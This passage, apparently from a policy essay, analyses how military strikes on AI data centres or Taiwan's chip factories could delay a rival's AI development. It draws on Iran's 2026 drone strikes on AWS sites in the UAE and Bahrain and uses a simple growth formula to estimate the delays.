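An attack that did get through would probably do serious damage. A training site cannot move and is far too big to hide. The Associated Press reporter Kelvin Chan (2026) points out in *Iran's revenge* that guards and fences at such sites are there to stop intruders and do nothing against missiles. The large transformers and gas turbines outside the server halls can take years to replace, so an attacker might cause a long outage without destroying any chips.

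The chips come from very few factories. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. Building a new factory takes two to four years, sometimes longer. Customers have booked all of TSMC's capacity for its newest generation of chips through 2028. Nearly all the memory comes from three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

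Bombing a data centre destroys chips that the rival already has, while bombing TSMC's factories in Taiwan would leave those chips running but stop most new ones, including replacements, from arriving. TSMC's first factory in Arizona makes an older generation of chips and could not fill the gap. For an attacker that wanted a long delay, the factories in Taiwan would be better targets than any data centre in Texas.

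Whether China would want to destroy them is less clear. Some people have long thought that Taiwan's chip industry, its "silicon shield", discourages a Chinese attack. An article in Lawfare suggests that American export controls could weaken the shield, because China now has less access to Taiwan's best chips and so less to lose. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Both could be right, since Chinese AI developers get few of TSMC's best chips while the rest of Chinese industry depends heavily on ordinary ones. An attack on Taiwan could also bring in the United States, starting a war that China might have hoped to avoid by bombing only data centres.

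### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The only real test so far came in the Gulf. Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged that morning. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, and Amazon also said the drone had landed close to the site. Iran said it had targeted the building.

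The attacks damaged the structures and cut the power. In places, water from the fire-fighting systems ruined still more equipment.

Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of one another. That is far enough apart to keep a fire or flood from affecting them all, but Iran could reach every one. Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Amazon's design can withstand the loss of one zone but not a coordinated attack on several.

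AWS's basic storage, database and computing services failed across the UAE. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported disruption, as did the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, and the data company Snowflake. The business news service EnterpriseAM reported that many of the affected apps soon came back because their owners moved them to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM also had to move its own website and restore missing data by hand.

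Repairs have taken much longer than Amazon expected. AWS first said it would take several hours to restore connections, but soon changed this to "at least a day", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By 30 April the estimate was several months, and AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline by then, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening, and the UAE was considering building data centres underground.

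The first morning's attack did not cause all of this delay. On 31 March Iran named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, and the next day it hit an AWS site in Bahrain again and started a fire, News On AIR (2026) reported. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" the centre of Amazon's operation there, though w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation from AWS. Amazon also had little reason to hurry back into a war zone when it could serve most customers from elsewhere. Six months is therefore a poor estimate of how long a single raid would close a site in peacetime.

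Iran gave several reasons for the attacks. The Fars news agency said that Iran had hit the Bahrain site to find out its role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The Revolutionary Guards later said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in April they called the new strike on Bahrain retaliation for the "assassinations" of Iranians. Nobody outside the US government knows whether the strikes affected any military work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that the more sensitive government data stays in US facilities, but that some contractor data may have been affected.

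None of these reasons concerned stopping the United States from building more powerful AI. Iran was already at war and retaliating, so it did not have to worry that bombing a data centre would start a war. It hit cloud sites in two neighbouring countries, a short flight from its coast, rather than the American sites where developers train frontier models, which its drones could not have reached from Iranian territory. The strikes are good evidence that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair, but very weak evidence about whether China or the United States would dare to attack the other's.

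Most of Amazon's customers recovered because they had backups in another region or could still copy their data out, while anything stored only in the ruined zone was lost. Model weights would likewise survive a strike if they were backed up elsewhere or could still be copied out. Amazon owned the building and had engineers on the spot, yet it expected an outage of hours that turned into months. An attacker relying on satellite photographs could misjudge the length of an outage just as badly, in either direction.

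### How much time a strike would buy

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a rival's compute grows by a factor of g each year and a strike destroys a fraction f of it. The rival now has 1 − f of what it had before. If its compute keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it gets back to its old level after D years, where (1 − f) × g^D = 1. Rearranging gives:

D = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

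OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so g = 4 suits a fast-growing company. A lower figure is more realistic for a whole country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. The last column of the table shows the delays if growth slowed to 1.5. All delays are in months.

| Share of compute destroyed | g = 4 | g = 2.6 | g = 1.5 |
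| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 50 percent | 6 | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| 90 percent | 20 | 29 | 68 |

A strike delays a rival less if the rival is growing quickly, because most of the chips it will have in a year have not arrived yet, so nobody can bomb them.

An attack that completely destroyed the five largest American sites would eliminate about 4.4 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that the world had about 22 million at the end of 2025. At the current growth rate it would now have about 50 million, of which perhaps 36 million are in the United States. The five sites would then be about 12 percent of American compute, and losing them would set the country back about a month and a half. To cancel out a seven-month American lead, China would have to destroy about 43 percent of American compute, which means dozens of sites. These numbers are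 rough, but they would have to be very wrong for a handful of missiles to be decisive.

The formula treats compute as the only limit on progress. It assumes that the attacker strikes once and that the rival's compute then keeps growing at the same percentage rate as before. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because it means that a rival that loses half its chips will also receive only half as many new ones. That could happen if the rival lost its revenue or had nowhere to put new chips.

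If the factories are still working and other sites have room, however, the chips the rival has already ordered will keep arriving on schedule, and it will regain its old total in ln(1 + f)/ln(g) years. With g = 2.6, that takes five months after a loss of half and eight months after a loss of 90 percent. Two years after losing 90 percent, the rival would be less than two months behind where it would have been without the strike.

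The chip shortage, however, makes lost compute harder to replace. In a glut, a rich company could quickly buy replacements, but in 2026 it would have to wait its turn or take chips from somebody else. If shortages or an attack on the chip factories cut compute growth from 2.6x to 1.5x a year, losing half its compute would set a company back 20 months instead of nine.

An American strike on Chinese data centres would probably cause a longer delay than a Chinese strike that destroyed the same share of American ones, because China would find it harder to replace the lost chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The difference in delay is another reason to think, as Burdette and Demelash do, that the state in the lead is the more likely attacker.

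A strike doesn't destroy better algorithms, and they shorten the delay it causes. Suppose new methods multiply what each chip can do by h every year. The denominator of the formula then becomes ln(g) + ln(h). With g = 2.6 and an illustrative h of 3, the delay from losing half the compute falls from nine months to four, and the delay from losing 90 percent falls from 29 months to 13. But researchers need chips to test new methods. Most of the compute OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a big enough strike would also reduce h.

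The developer can limit the effect on its research by moving chips from customers to research. If it used to split them evenly, losing half need not slow research at all. Losing 90 percent would leave research with a fifth of its former compute, a delay of about 20 months at g = 2.6 if methods do not improve. An attacker would therefore gain almost nothing from destroying half of such a company's chips, but a lot from destroying nearly all of them. Spare capacity of the kind that AGI Rideout recommends would make it harder to destroy that many.

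A strike could plausibly delay a rival by anywhere from a few weeks, for a raid on a handful of sites, to two years or more, for a campaign that destroyed nearly everything and the factories too. A few months could still be valuable if AI is speeding up its own development, but the attacker would have to use them well. Nine months might be enough to catch up with a rival that had been seven months ahead, but not to build new missile submarines. The victim might also respond as Iraq did after Osirak, by spending far more and hiding the work.

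An attacker that needed a longer delay would have to strike again. With g = 2.6, it would have to destroy half of the rival's compute about every nine months just to stop the total from growing, and it would risk nuclear retaliation each time.
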